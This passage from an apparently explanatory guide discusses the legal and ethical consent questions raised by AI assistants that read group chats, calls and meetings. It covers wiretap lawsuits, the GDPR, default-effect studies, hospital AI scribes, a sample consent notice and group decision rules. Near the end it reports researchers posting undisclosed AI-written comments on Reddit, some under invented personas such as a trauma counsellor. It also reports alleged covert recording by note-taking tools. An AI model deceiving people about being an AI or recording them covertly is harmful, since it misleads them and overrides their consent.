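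| *Chamberlain v. Granola*, same federal district | Speech in online meetings | Filed 30 July 2026; no ruling reported |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, state court, Alameda County | Speech on the telephone | Filed late July 2026; no ruling reported |
| *Thele v. Google*, federal court, California | Mostly writing (Gmail and Chat), and calls in Meet | Dismissed 7 July 2026; the plaintiffs have amended their complaint |
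| *Subia v. Meta Platforms*, over AI glasses | Speech face to face | Proposed class action; no class certified by late November |

Otter sends a visible bot into online meetings to transcribe what people say. Justin Brewer, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Otter, never had an account and says another participant's bot recorded him. Otter argued that it only acts for whoever invites it. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Judge Eumi Lee didn't accept this because the plaintiffs allege that Otter keeps conversations and uses them to develop its own models. If that is true, Otter could be a third-party eavesdropper.

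Lee also let claims under Illinois's law on biometric data proceed, because the software allegedly takes voiceprints, but dismissed the computer hacking claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The general claim of invasion of privacy survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, and failed for those who just called their conversations "sensitive". A person in Ines's position would do better to point to the hospital appointment than to the general privacy of the channel.

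The judge ruled only on allegations, and no customer was a defendant. O'Connell, who advises wealth management firms, therefore overstates the order by reading it as a holding that note-takers are liable as listeners and that consent laws also apply to their customers. But Otter's terms tell account holders to make sure they have the permissions they need, so a customer who obtained none shouldn't count on Otter to take responsibility.

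The complaint against Granola goes further, because Granola has no visible bot. Its software captures sound from the user's microphone and computer, and the company promises on its website that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola can post a notice in the meeting chat or put a mark on the user's video, but only if the user switches these on. PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models* adds that, on some plans, the company trains on anonymised meeting data unless the user turns this off, and that it can't remove data from a model afterwards. Tarra Chamberlain, who brought the suit, has no Granola account, so she can't change any of these settings.

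If Chamberlain's allegations are right, Granola's customers can't treat the other participants' silence as agreement, because people can't object to something they can't notice. Otter can at least argue that everybody saw its bot. Her weak point is the federal claim, because the Granola user is a party to the conversation and has consented. She also lives in Florida, which Barnes & Thornburg expects to make a nationwide class harder to establish if only the California claims survive.

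SoundHound supplies a voice agent that answers restaurants' phones. The plaintiff in a lawsuit over the agent called a Chipotle, heard that the call would be recorded, and gave her name and card details. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) singles out her argument that this notice didn't tell her another company was receiving the call and using it to improve its AI. This is the earlier distinction between presence and processing, now made as a legal claim. If the court accepts her argument, a banner saying "this meeting is being recorded" may not be enough for a note-taker that also trains on the meeting.

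Levine (2026), in *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit*, reports an allegation that Meta's glasses, which are supposed to wait for the wake phrase "Hey Meta", recorded conversations when nobody had said it. Meta says it has resolved the issue. An installer who relies on a wake word or an @-mention to avoid needing consent needs it to work every time.

The Google Gemini case is the only one of the five that mainly concerns written messages. The plaintiffs said Google had turned Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it could read private communications. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case because they hadn't shown any harm. "Most importantly, plaintiffs have not alleged that their own data has been impacted," she wrote (quoted in Reuters, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, 2026). She gave them 21 days to amend their complaint, and they did.

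*The Collapse of Capability Theory* calls rulings like this incompatible with the capability test, since one judge accepts what a technology could do and another demands proof of what it did, but the two requirements address different questions. Capability helps decide whether the provider is a third party. Standing, the requirement that a federal plaintiff show a concrete injury, decides whether the court may hear the case at all. A plaintiff in federal court can therefore meet the capability test and still lack standing. The standing requirement is probably also why the SoundHound plaintiff brought only state claims in a state court, where standing can be easier to show.

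The standing requirement favours an assistant that reads messages without revealing their contents. A member of the sales channel could much more easily show what the assistant did with her message if it had announced her hospital appointment than if it had only stored the message. Wise also thought the plaintiffs didn't need an injunction because, as Wen reports, they could remove the risk by disabling the feature. That reasoning wouldn't apply to Ines, who may have no right to disable anything, or to somebody who writes to a Gmail user from another service.

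The older litigation over Gmail's advertising is a better guide for non-users who write to users. In 2013 a federal judge in California rejected the argument that people agreed to Google's scanning simply by emailing a Gmail user. But she dismissed the claim under section 632, because people who send emails know that the recipient has a copy and can pass it on, so they can hardly expect not to be recorded. The next year she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, partly because people differed in what they had known about the scanning.

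Members of a work channel know that it keeps a history, so a claim that the assistant recorded a confidential conversation would probably be weaker for the channel than for a call. The wiretap laws also require interception, which courts generally take to mean acquiring a message in transit. An assistant that reads last month's messages isn't doing that, but one that receives each new message as somebody posts it comes closer, and no court seems to have settled whether that counts. A separate federal law protects stored messages, but it lets whoever provides the service authorise access, which usually helps the employer in a work channel.

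### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any automated handling of information about an identifiable person, spoken or written, whether or not the assistant intercepted anything. Britain has kept nearly the same rules.

The GDPR exempts what people do in a "purely personal or household activity". Someone who asks ChatGPT to search their old texts for the name of a restaurant is very likely exempt. The company that supplies the tool is not, so OpenAI and Meta may have duties to a person's friends even when the person has none. The EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled that the exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her fellow volunteers on a public web page. By the same reasoning, someone whose personal agent passes remarks from a family chat to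 strangers could lose the exemption. An employer or the owner of a public forum can't use it at all.

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and an organisation needs only one of them. A company that adds an assistant to its sales channel would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests". It must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and make sure that the channel members' interests don't outweigh its own. Keeping customer records current is clearly a genuine interest. The company would find it harder to show that it needs to read every message if an assistant that read only the messages mentioning it would do the job nearly as well.

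In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how to weigh the interests. People's reasonable expectations count, and publishing the required information doesn't by itself mean that they expect the processing. A line in the staff handbook therefore isn't enough to show that members expect an AI system to read their channel if they still name only their colleagues when asked who reads it.

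If an organisation relies on legitimate interests to process someone's data, that person can object for reasons to do with their own situation. The organisation must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It must also tell people about this right clearly and separately from other information. The right is somewhat weaker than an opt-out, because Ines has to give a reason and the company may contest it.

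The rules are much stricter for information about health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, ethnic origin, sex life and a few other sensitive matters. Legitimate interests aren't enough for these. The organisation usually needs the person's explicit consent, or must show that one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as that the person has obviously made the information public. Saltmarsh's husband hasn't done that himself, whatever she wrote on the forum. Even a trivial remark can trigger these rules. In the Lindqvist case, the court counted a mention that a colleague had injured her foot as health data.

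Two later judgments make this a serious problem for ambient AI. In 2022 the Court of Justice decided that information which indirectly reveals something sensitive also counts as sensitive data, so five postponed Thursday calls could become health data once an assistant concludes from them that Ines is ill. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the strict rules apply to the whole collection. Taken literally, that would cover nearly every busy work channel, which is a good legal reason to remove sensitive remarks before the assistant saves anything.

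Consent rarely solves the problem at work. In 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board called it problematic for employers to rely on their employees' consent, because people who fear consequences can't refuse freely. The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. For example, a film crew may want to film part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming. But if an AI assistant reads the only channel the sales team works in, employees who object have no equivalent place to work.

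The buyer who is leaving in March also has rights, although she wrote nothing in the channel. A company that gets information about someone from another source must normally tell that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Most sales teams probably don't consider this when they let an assistant write in their customer records.

National laws and newer EU rules add to the GDPR, particularly for speech. Recording someone's private speech without permission is a crime in Germany, so a secret note-taker carries a much greater legal risk there than a chat assistant. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, and some meeting tools offer similar features.

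PPC Land reports that in July 2026 the Board adopted guidelines on scraping the web for generative AI. The Board concluded that consent will most probably not work as a legal ground for collection on that scale, and that people don't consent to scraping by putting information on an open page. Mumsnet's users, then, haven't agreed to AI training just because anyone can read the forum. The guidelines don't cover an assistant that a forum's own staff install, but it would be odd if openness counted as consent there. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including one that would make it easier to rely on legitimate interests for AI, so an installer should check the current text.

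### What to check before installing

- *Places.* Which states and countries are the members in, and does any of them require everyone's consent?
- *Speech.* If the system listens to calls or meetings, has everyone agreed before it starts, including people without an account?
- *The vendor's own use.* May the vendor use what it reads to improve its products, and does the notice tell people so?
- *Voices.* Does the system take voiceprints to tell speakers apart?
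- *Legal ground.* If anyone is in the EU or Britain, which ground does the organisation rely on, and has it written down why?
- *Sensitive remarks.* Can the system keep health, religion and similar matters out of its memory store?
- *Objections.* Can the organisation actually stop using one person's messages, and who will tell outsiders such as the buyer?

A lawyer should look at the answers if any call crosses a border, or if the vendor trains on the messages by default.

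An installer can complete the whole list and still do something the members would object to. Suppose that Ines's company and all eleven members are in Texas, that the manager added the assistant, and that the contract bars the vendor from using the messages for its own purposes. The wiretap laws would probably permit the reading, and nobody would have to tell Ines about it. If the manager later asks the assistant how reliable she has been this year, laws against disability discrimination may limit what the manager does with the answer, but they wouldn't stop the assistant from giving it.

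In the EU the company would have to tell Ines, and the hospital appointment would have stronger protection. The company could perhaps still rely on legitimate interests to let the assistant note that she answers Tom faster than she answers anyone else, or that she called the new price list a mess. Neither detail is sensitive in the legal sense, but Ines might well have kept both to herself if asked first.

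## Choosing between asking first, allowing objection and giving notice

Somebody could ask Ines and her ten colleagues for consent in an afternoon. Asking a server with a thousand members is harder, because most of them won't answer, and whoever installs the AI has to decide whether silence counts as consent. Several experiments show how much depends on that decision, though in the one most similar to an AI reader, the readers stayed about six minutes in each room.

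### What happened when researchers announced themselves

For *Go Away* (2004), Hudson and Bruckman entered chatrooms in March 2003 to find out how people react to researchers. Bruckman had published strict guidelines for online research the year before. They used ICQ Chat, which ran on IRC servers but had a web page that people without much technical knowledge could use. Each evening at ten they picked rooms at random, in equal numbers from four size groups that ranged from two to four people up to thirty or more.

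The researchers entered each chatroom under the name "Chat Study" and waited a minute. In some rooms they then wrote nothing. In others they announced that they were recording the room for a study of language use. In a third group, the announcement added that anyone who didn't want to be recorded could send them a short private message. In a fourth, it asked people to send one if they were *willing* to be recorded. The researchers left after five more minutes, unless somebody had already thrown them out.

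They sampled 525 rooms and analysed the 137 in which people were talking and a moderator was present, since only moderators can remove people.

| What the researchers posted | Rooms | Share that removed them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 29% |
| We are recording | 34 | 56% |
| We are recording, tell us if you object | 36 | 72% |
| May we record you? | 39 | 62% |

Moderators removed the researchers from 63.3% of the rooms where they posted a message, about 2.2 times the rate in rooms where they posted nothing. Removal rates did not differ significantly among the three messages, so asking for permission was received no better than announcing the recording.

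A larger figure in the article, that the researchers were "nearly four times more likely" to be removed if they wrote something, comes from a regression and refers to odds, meaning the chance of removal divided by the chance of staying. The finding that every 13 additional people in a room cut the likelihood of removal in half also refers to odds. If a small room has an 80% chance of removing the researchers, the odds are four to one. Halving them gives two to one, which is a 67% chance rather than 40%. Each additional moderator raised the odds by about 12%.

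Hudson and Bruckman take the effect of room size as a sign that people in small rooms feel more private, as Eysenbach and Till had suggested. Hudson and Bruckman also want more research on the reasons. A stranger is also easier to notice among five people than among fifty.

Moderators could type a reason when they removed someone. Of the 77 removals, 13 came with a complaint about spam or advertising, and 10 with an objection to being studied, such as "No thanks, we gave at the office." Many of the others came with only an insult.

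Almost nobody opted in or out. In the rooms where people could opt in, 4 of 766 did, and in the rooms where they could opt out, 2 of 443 did.

### What silence shows

On a server of 1,000 people, these rates would produce nearly opposite results. Under opt-in, 4 in 766 is 0.52%, so the AI could use the messages of about 5 people. Under opt-out, 2 in 443 is 0.45%, so about 5 people would opt out and the AI could use the messages of the other 995. This difference could arise even if members held the same opinions in both cases, because nearly all of them would do nothing and the default would apply to them.

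Six replies are too few for a reliable forecast, and the totals of 766 and 443 include people in rooms that removed the researchers before anyone had much time to answer. A well-liked server owner would surely get more replies. But even if ten times as many people answered, opt-in would cover about 50 members and opt-out about 950.

The opt-out rooms also show that silence can be misleading. Counting only formal refusals would suggest that 99.5% of people there accepted the recording, but moderators had removed the researchers from nearly three quarters of those rooms. A few people crudely told the researchers to go away but did not send the private message required to opt out.

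Because silence is such weak evidence of what members want, the installer has to consider which mistake would be worse. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 members would be happy with the assistant if they thought about it, and 400 would not. Opt-in would leave out about 595 of the 600, and opt-out would include about 395 of the 400. If the assistant only tells members when the next meeting is, leaving out willing people may well be worse, because many of them lose something useful, while including unwilling people harms hardly anyone. If it answers a manager's questions about members, including unwilling people is much worse.

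### Whether asking is impracticable

The experiment doesn't show how many people objected to being studied. Hudson and Bruckman acknowledge that they can't separate those people from others who were annoyed by the request itself, which was longer than most chat messages and came from a stranger. Some people in the opt-in rooms may also not have believed that strangers would record only the volunteers. And because moderators decided whether to remove the researchers, one irritated moderator could remove them from a room of forty people who didn't care.

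Hudson and Bruckman conclude that getting consent in existing chatrooms is impracticable, at least for outsiders. Impracticability is one of the conditions for waiving consent, so they think review boards could often grant a waiver if a study also met the others. They don't claim to settle whether such research is right. On a utilitarian view, people who never learn of a study aren't harmed by it, but on a rights-based view, ignoring their right to choose is itself a harm. They call the assumption that people will never find out "arguably tenuous". That assumption is false for an assistant in a group chat, because the assistant's first useful answer shows everybody that it has been reading.

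Chatroom users' annoyance with researchers is weak evidence that consent is impracticable for a system that stays for months. The researchers had a few minutes in a room where they were strangers. An installer usually belongs to the group or runs it, and can raise the matter, answer questions and remind people over a week. Asking also causes the same small annoyance whether the reading lasts six minutes or two years, so it is easier to justify for a long stay. Researchers who want to observe ordinary talk have a reason not to disturb it, but an assistant that joins in will change the talk anyway.

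As in research, a single message to a large group of people who come and go will get few answers. The owner of an open server with thousands of members may be unable to ask everyone. But a researcher in that position still has to convince a review board that the risk is minimal, while nobody checks the server's owner. The owner should therefore treat the difficulty as a reason to choose a system that needs less consent, such as one that receives only the messages addressed to it.

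Hudson and Bruckman instead suggest creating a new chatroom for the research, so that people know about it when they enter. An installer can likewise add a channel where the assistant reads everything and keep it out of the existing channels. Members who want its help will then move their questions there, and nobody has to guess whether the others mind.

### Defaults outside the chatroom

People follow defaults in many other settings, though usually less completely. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked 277 members of an online survey panel whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. When people saw an empty box beside "Notify me", 48.2% ticked it. When the empty box was beside "Do NOT notify me", 96.3% agreed to the notifications by leaving it empty. When the boxes were already ticked, agreement was 73.8% with the positive wording and 69.2%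 with the negative wording. Both the wording and the default therefore affected how many people agreed.

Johnson and colleagues' second experiment, with 235 people, included a form with yes and no buttons, neither selected in advance. People had to pick one to finish the questionnaire. With the positive wording, 88.5% said yes, compared with 59.9% when "no" was selected in advance. Johnson and colleagues recommend this kind of forced choice because it stops people from agreeing or refusing by inertia. They caution that their panel was already well disposed towards surveys, so the figures can't show which default comes closest to what people want in general.

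The default effect in the second experiment may not be reliable. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment with 1,920 people and found no default effect, although more people agreed when the wording was positive. They did confirm a well-known default effect on willingness to donate organs in the same study.

The wider evidence that defaults affect choices is strong. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out, with 73,675 participants. On yes-or-no choices, opt-out raised the share who took the option by about 27 percentage points on average, but the effect varied a great deal. Opt-out clearly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, made no clear difference in ten and lowered uptake in two. Defaults had a larger effect when people saw them as a recommendation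 or as the status quo. An assistant that a manager has switched on, with a note that anyone may object, will probably strike people as both.

*The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. People spend a few seconds on a message in a busy channel, so an installer who chooses opt-out should give them at least several days to object and announce the choice more than once. Even that may not be enough, because participants in these experiments were shown the question, but members of a channel may never see it. That is probably why the gap in the chatrooms was so much larger than 27 points.

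### What patients agree to

Hospitals have started to ask people individually, with very different results from the chatrooms. Godsey, Galloway and colleagues (2026), in *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, reviewed the records of 9,522 patients at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Florida that wanted to use cameras and sensors in their rooms. Of these patients, 95.8% agreed, 1.9% refused or later withdrew, and the other 2.2% had no completed consent. The cameras stayed off unless consent was recorded, and turned off automatically if a patient withdrew it.

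This is opt-in, and it reached nearly everybody, whereas about one person in 190 volunteered in the chatrooms. So opt-in doesn't have to leave a system with almost no users. It works if someone people recognise asks them individually when they are already dealing with forms.

Those circumstances also make the agreement less convincing. People being admitted to hospital are often ill and sign what they are given, and some may fear worse care if they refuse, even though the form stated that refusing would not affect their care. Godsey and colleagues warn that a recorded yes doesn't establish that a patient understood or felt free to refuse.

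Refusal rates may understate how many patients mind an AI that writes the doctor's notes from the conversation. At Kaiser Permanente in California, fewer than 0.5% of patients refused such a tool when clinics used signs or a spoken explanation. But when Stanford surveyed 2,202 patients who had been through a visit with one, 18.9% said they would not like the doctor to use it again and 73.6% said they would, according to *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*. These were different patients and different questions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, some people probably accept the tool in the consulting room but would rather have done without it. A doctor in New York explained why patients might not refuse: "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

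That doctor took part in a study that is useful to anyone writing a notice. For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) observed and interviewed 18 clinicians at NYU Langone Health and surveyed 103 of its patients who had experience with these tools. After a brief explanation, 84 patients (81.6%) consented. Only 57 (55.3%) consented when the explanation also covered the AI's features, data storage and a company's involvement.

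The longer text may have frightened people who had no real objection. The clinicians had seen something similar, and one reported that some patients become suspicious simply because the doctor asks. Alternatively, the 27 patients who changed their minds may have learned of the storage and the company only from the longer text, and so had never agreed to them. The patients' other answers favour this second explanation. Nearly all of them (98.1%) rated who has access to the recordings as important to their decision, and 59.2% did not want the vendor to have their data at all. An installer who gets more people to agree by leaving out the storage and the company has mostly collected agreement to something other than what the system does.

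The study is limited because saying no in a survey is easier than refusing a doctor in person, and because all the patients spoke English and most were graduates. But a group chat may be closer to a survey than to a consulting room, because people can answer without anyone watching their face.

Patients also disagree about how often someone should ask. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, surveyed patients in the waiting room of a British fracture clinic and got 54 usable answers. The largest group, 43.6%, wanted to give consent every time the AI was used, and only 10.9% wanted to give it once for all future visits. About a fifth preferred that doctors not use it at all. The sample is too small to trust the exact percentages, but it suggests that few people regard consent given once as permanent.

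Lawrence and colleagues recommend a two-step opt-in, in which patients receive information before the visit and confirm their consent just before the recording starts. They also suggest that patients could agree to the tool for routine visits but not for others, such as mental health assessments. Separate consent for different kinds of conversation suits AI systems that read conversations well, since about a third of the patients in the survey said they would censor themselves on mental health if the tool were running, and about half on illegal activity.

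None of this helps if the person asking for consent can't answer questions about the tool. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a finding that only 66% of general practitioners had read the tools' terms and conditions, and only 59% routinely asked patients for consent. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* describes doctors who struggled to explain where the data went, and some who chose not to mention the tool in some visits. Whoever installs a system should know what it stores before asking anyone to agree to it.

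### Telling people afterwards

A researcher studying everyone who takes part in an online discussion can't ask for consent beforehand, because they can't know who will join. The usual remedy is debriefing, which means telling people after the study and letting them withdraw their data.

Software called Bartleby automatically messages people whose data researchers have collected. Each message has a link, and anyone who logs in can see exactly what was collected about them and tick a box to have it removed. Bartleby's designers tried it after two studies. On Twitter, it messaged 3,631 accounts, of which three logged in and one opted out. In a feminist discussion group on Reddit, it messaged 1,177 accounts, of which ten logged in and three opted out. Overall, fewer than one in a thousand accounts opted out, though Twitter's filters may have hidden some of the messages.

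On Reddit, 22 people answered the message directly, more than twice as many as logged in. Some thanked the researchers and others swore at them. Many mistook the researchers for the group's moderators and complained about the moderators instead. As in the chatrooms, people often responded outside the channel that counted.

Bartleby is a decent arrangement for a study that only observes people, because the researchers can delete a person's data before publishing anything. It would be a poor substitute for consent to an assistant like the one in Ines's channel. If the assistant told her manager about the hospital appointment in May, the manager would still know about it after the entry was deleted in June. Everyone who responded to Bartleby's messages did so within a few days, so a person who ignores one notice will probably never respond to it.

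The table is worth copying, though. An assistant could send each member a monthly list of what it has saved from their messages. The list would show Ines whether the hospital appointment had been saved, which she would have to guess from a general notice.

### Whether joining a meeting is agreeing

Meetings seem to avoid the problem of treating silence as consent, because joining might count as a yes. *Jarvis* treats joining as consent, and there is a fair case for doing so. Jarvis appears in the participant list under its own name, has its own video tile and shows whether it is listening, so nobody could reasonably call it hidden. Most people would also say that a caller who hears "this call is recorded" and keeps talking has accepted the recording.

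Joining a meeting is good evidence of agreement to an AI agent's presence only if people who objected would have stayed away. Tom joins the Monday sales meeting because it is his job, and he would join whether he liked the agent or hated it, so the organiser can't infer his opinion from his attendance. His attendance would be better evidence if he could read about the agent in the invitation and had another way to take part, such as emailing his figures.

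The agent's name in the list also shows only that it is present, not whether it keeps a transcript or who can read it. Official guidance on AI note-taking in healthcare differs on whether telling people is enough. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of such guidance, an Australian commission allows notice by a poster in the waiting room, while a Saskatchewan checklist calls for express written consent.

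Jarvis's own trial is a reason not to treat joining once as broad consent. The 23 people who tried it in live meetings had filled in a consent form first, so their consent did not rest on joining alone. When the designers asked them afterwards where they would not want such an agent, they most often named formal or high-stakes occasions such as interviews, followed by private conversations with family and friends.

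If people are free to skip an event, such as a public online lecture, and the invitation explains that an AI will transcribe the questions, joining can reasonably count as consent. For a regular team meeting, the organiser should ask people privately beforehand and keep the AI out until they have answered. Asking aloud at the start is better than nothing, but few people will object in front of their manager.

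In a work channel, there may be no act of joining to treat as consent. Ines joined years before the assistant was added, and staying in a channel where she already works is even weaker evidence of consent than attending a meeting.

### Matching the form of consent to the system

The right choice depends on what the system does with the messages and how private the members consider the conversation. Notice is enough if a person who minds loses very little. Opt-out is acceptable if the harm to someone who minds but doesn't object would be small and the installer could undo it. In all other cases, the installer has to ask first.

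| What the system does | Members take the conversation as fairly open | Members take it as private |
|---|---|---|
| Receives only messages addressed to it and keeps nothing | Notice | Notice |
| Reads everything, keeps nothing and answers only in the group | Notice | Opt-out, with time to object before it starts |
| Keeps a record that stays in the group | The group agrees beforehand, then opt-out | Opt-in |
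| Takes messages to other groups or systems, or to the vendor for training | Opt-in for that use | Opt-in for that use |
| Builds up a picture of individuals | Opt-in by each person | Opt-in by each person, renewed from time to time |

If the law demands more, as California's does for recorded calls, the law decides. If a system fits several rows, the lowest one applies.

The third row is the most debatable because people who stay silent under an opt-out haven't consented in the strict sense. Opt-out is defensible in a fairly open group because the record holds only what members can already scroll back to and the group has discussed it first. Members of a private group have more reason to expect that nobody will keep what they write, so an installer shouldn't treat their silence as permission.

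On a large server, opt-in may well leave a useful assistant with five users in a thousand if the owner posts one message and waits. The Mayo Clinic's result shows that asking each person directly can do far better. The owner could ask members the next time they write something, with yes and no equally easy to choose. An owner who finds that too burdensome could install an assistant that searches the open threads when somebody asks it a question and saves nothing, which needs only notice on most public forums.

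A question with no default is a nuisance, which is a good reason not to ask about everything. A team that has to approve a bot for lunch orders will give less attention to the request that matters.

### A sample notice

The notice has to be short and cover both the assistant's presence and its processing. *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) compared a multi-step consent form with a single-step one in a small group of people. One participant called the longer form "more detailed, but more confusing". Several wanted the use of AI listed as a separate item, and some assumed that AI was already running in the background of any app. So a notice should mention the AI separately, not within a paragraph about software.

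For a channel like Ines's, where the assistant would keep customer records up to date, it might read:

> We would like to add an AI assistant to this channel. It will stay off until all eleven of us have answered the questions below.
>
> If we switch it on, it will read everything we write here, including our messages to each other and the channel's history. Telling it to be quiet will not stop it from reading.
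>
> It will copy news about customers into their records, which the whole sales department can see. We have set it not to save anything about us, such as illness or absences, but it may get this wrong. You can ask it at any time what it has saved and have it corrected or removed.
>
> The company that makes the assistant will keep its own copy of our messages for twelve months, even if we delete them here.
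>
> 1. May the assistant read what you write in this channel? Yes / No
> 2. May it copy what you write about customers into their records? Yes / No
> 3. May the company that makes it use your messages to improve its products? Yes / No
>
> Please send your answers to Tom by Friday week. You don't have to give a reason, and you can change your answers later. Tom will tell our manager only how many people said no. If anybody says no to the first question, the assistant stays off while we work out what to do.

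The three questions are separate because agreeing to one use doesn't mean agreeing to the others. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) makes this point about AI recording in children's emergency care, where one recording may be used for medical notes, staff training and software development. The third question should be left out if the contract already forbids the vendor to use the messages.

Each question lists both answers with neither preselected, so nobody agrees by default. Tom collects the answers because people find it easier to refuse a colleague than the person who writes their appraisals. One of the patients in New York similarly wanted the front desk to ask instead of the doctor. Most people have a poor idea of what bots can access, so the notice explicitly mentions the vendor's copy and the fact that the bot reads old messages.

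A single decision about consent can't cover a system that reads for years. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* treats consent to AI note-taking as an ongoing negotiation, because patients may ask the doctor to switch the tool off halfway through a visit, and recommends visible pause controls. In a channel, the installer can pin the notice at the top, explain how to pause the reading if the product allows it, and ask again whenever the assistant starts doing something new. The change Anthropic made to Claude Tag in August would have been a reason to ask again.

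A bot that receives only the messages addressed to it needs much less:

> This channel has a bot that answers questions about opening hours. It receives only messages that start with its name, and it doesn't keep them.

Either text is useful only if it is accurate, so before posting one, the installer should plant the invented news about Brandt and check that the assistant forgets what it is supposed to forget according to the notice.

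## Settling whose agreement counts, and handling newcomers and refusals

Suppose ten of the eleven people in Ines's channel answer yes to every question in the notice, and Ruth answers no to the first one. The assistant stays off for now, but the team still has to decide whether one refusal outweighs ten agreements. If a group doesn't choose a rule before asking, its most persistent member will probably decide the outcome.

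### Five rules a group could use

| Rule | What it takes to let the AI in | Whom the AI may read against their will |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may bring an AI | One person wants it | Everyone else |
| The administrator decides | The administrator wants it | Any ordinary member |
| A majority decides | More than half say yes | Nearly half the group |
| Everyone must agree | Nobody says no | Nobody |
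| Each person decides for their own messages | One person says yes for themselves | Nobody, if the system can really leave people out |

Requiring everyone's agreement protects Ruth completely, but large groups can rarely get it. If each member agrees independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all *n* members agree is 0.9ⁿ, which is 43% in a group of 8, 31% in the sales channel and 12% in a group of 20. For a group of 20 to have an even chance, each member would have to be about 97% likely to agree. Real colleagues influence each other and often think alike, so the true chances of unanimous agreement are probably somewhat higher.

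The same arithmetic is an argument against a rule that lets any member bring an AI. If each member is 10% likely to connect one, the chance that at least one does is 57% in a group of 8 and 88% in a group of 20. Under this rule, large groups will nearly always have an AI reader, even if nine members in ten would never install one.

With the same 90% chance of a yes from each person, a majority vote of the sales team would pass more than 99.9% of the time, usually over the objection of one or two people. Majority voting is sensible for choosing a meeting time but a poor way to decide whether software may keep notes on Ruth, because the other ten would be giving away something that belongs to her.

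Margheim (2026), in *Experiments in Informed Consent on a Fandom Discord Server*, describes a vote in a larger group. Margheim, an anthropologist, wanted to observe an invite-only server of about 125 people who wrote fan fiction about the television series *Supernatural*. The administrators agreed first and signed consent forms. They then opened one new channel to Margheim, who explained the project and answered questions there. The members then voted in a poll, and everyone who voted said yes.

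Margheim planned to drop the project if a notable share voted no, but hadn't decided how large that share had to be, and calls this a significant weakness. The poll also showed only totals, so Margheim couldn't tell whether the people who later wrote in the server had voted. A unanimous result is encouraging, but some people who minded may not have voted. A group voting on an assistant should set the threshold beforehand and record who has voted, though not necessarily how they voted.

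### What an administrator can decide for others

In 2001 a student, whom Bruckman calls Jane in *Studying the Amateur Artist*, asked the leader of an online group for permission to study it. The leader refused before Jane could explain what she wanted to do, because another researcher had been there six months earlier and had left members feeling that their privacy had been violated. He told Jane never to come back, even as an ordinary participant, and threatened to write to her university.

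He had good reason to be protective, but he decided for everybody without hearing the proposal, and some members might have enjoyed taking part. Bruckman thinks it is debatable whether Jane had to ask him at all, since Jane could have approached the members one by one. Still, Bruckman teaches her students to ask group leaders first in most situations.

The leader's refusal denied the members an opportunity, but an equally hasty yes could have taken away their privacy, perhaps without their ever knowing. It therefore makes sense to accept an administrator's no as final and to treat a yes as permission to start asking the members.

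Medical researchers have reached much the same position on trials that assign whole hospitals, schools or towns to a treatment. *The Ottawa Statement* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) says that the gatekeepers of such groups should not consent on behalf of the individuals in them. One person can properly consent for another if they know that person's values well and the person can't decide for themselves. The owner of a Discord server rarely knows the members that well, and the members can decide for themselves.

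The statement does let gatekeepers give permission for the *group* to take part, provided that their role includes such decisions and that members recognise their authority. A Slack administrator clearly has authority over which apps the company installs, but members may not recognise that person's authority to let an app keep notes on them, or even notice that the administrator has decided anything. For example, Anthropic lets administrators list name patterns for Claude Tag, and Claude then joins any new public channel whose name matches one, as long as they have switched it on there.

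### The experiment on r/changemyview

A well-known dispute over moderators' permission concerned AI that wrote to people rather than reading their conversations. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there to test whether AI could change people's minds. They didn't say that an AI had written them. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

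The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. In an April 2025 forum post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they said that their rules forbid undisclosed AI and that they would have declined if the researchers had asked. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers eventually apologised, abandoned publication and stopped using the data.

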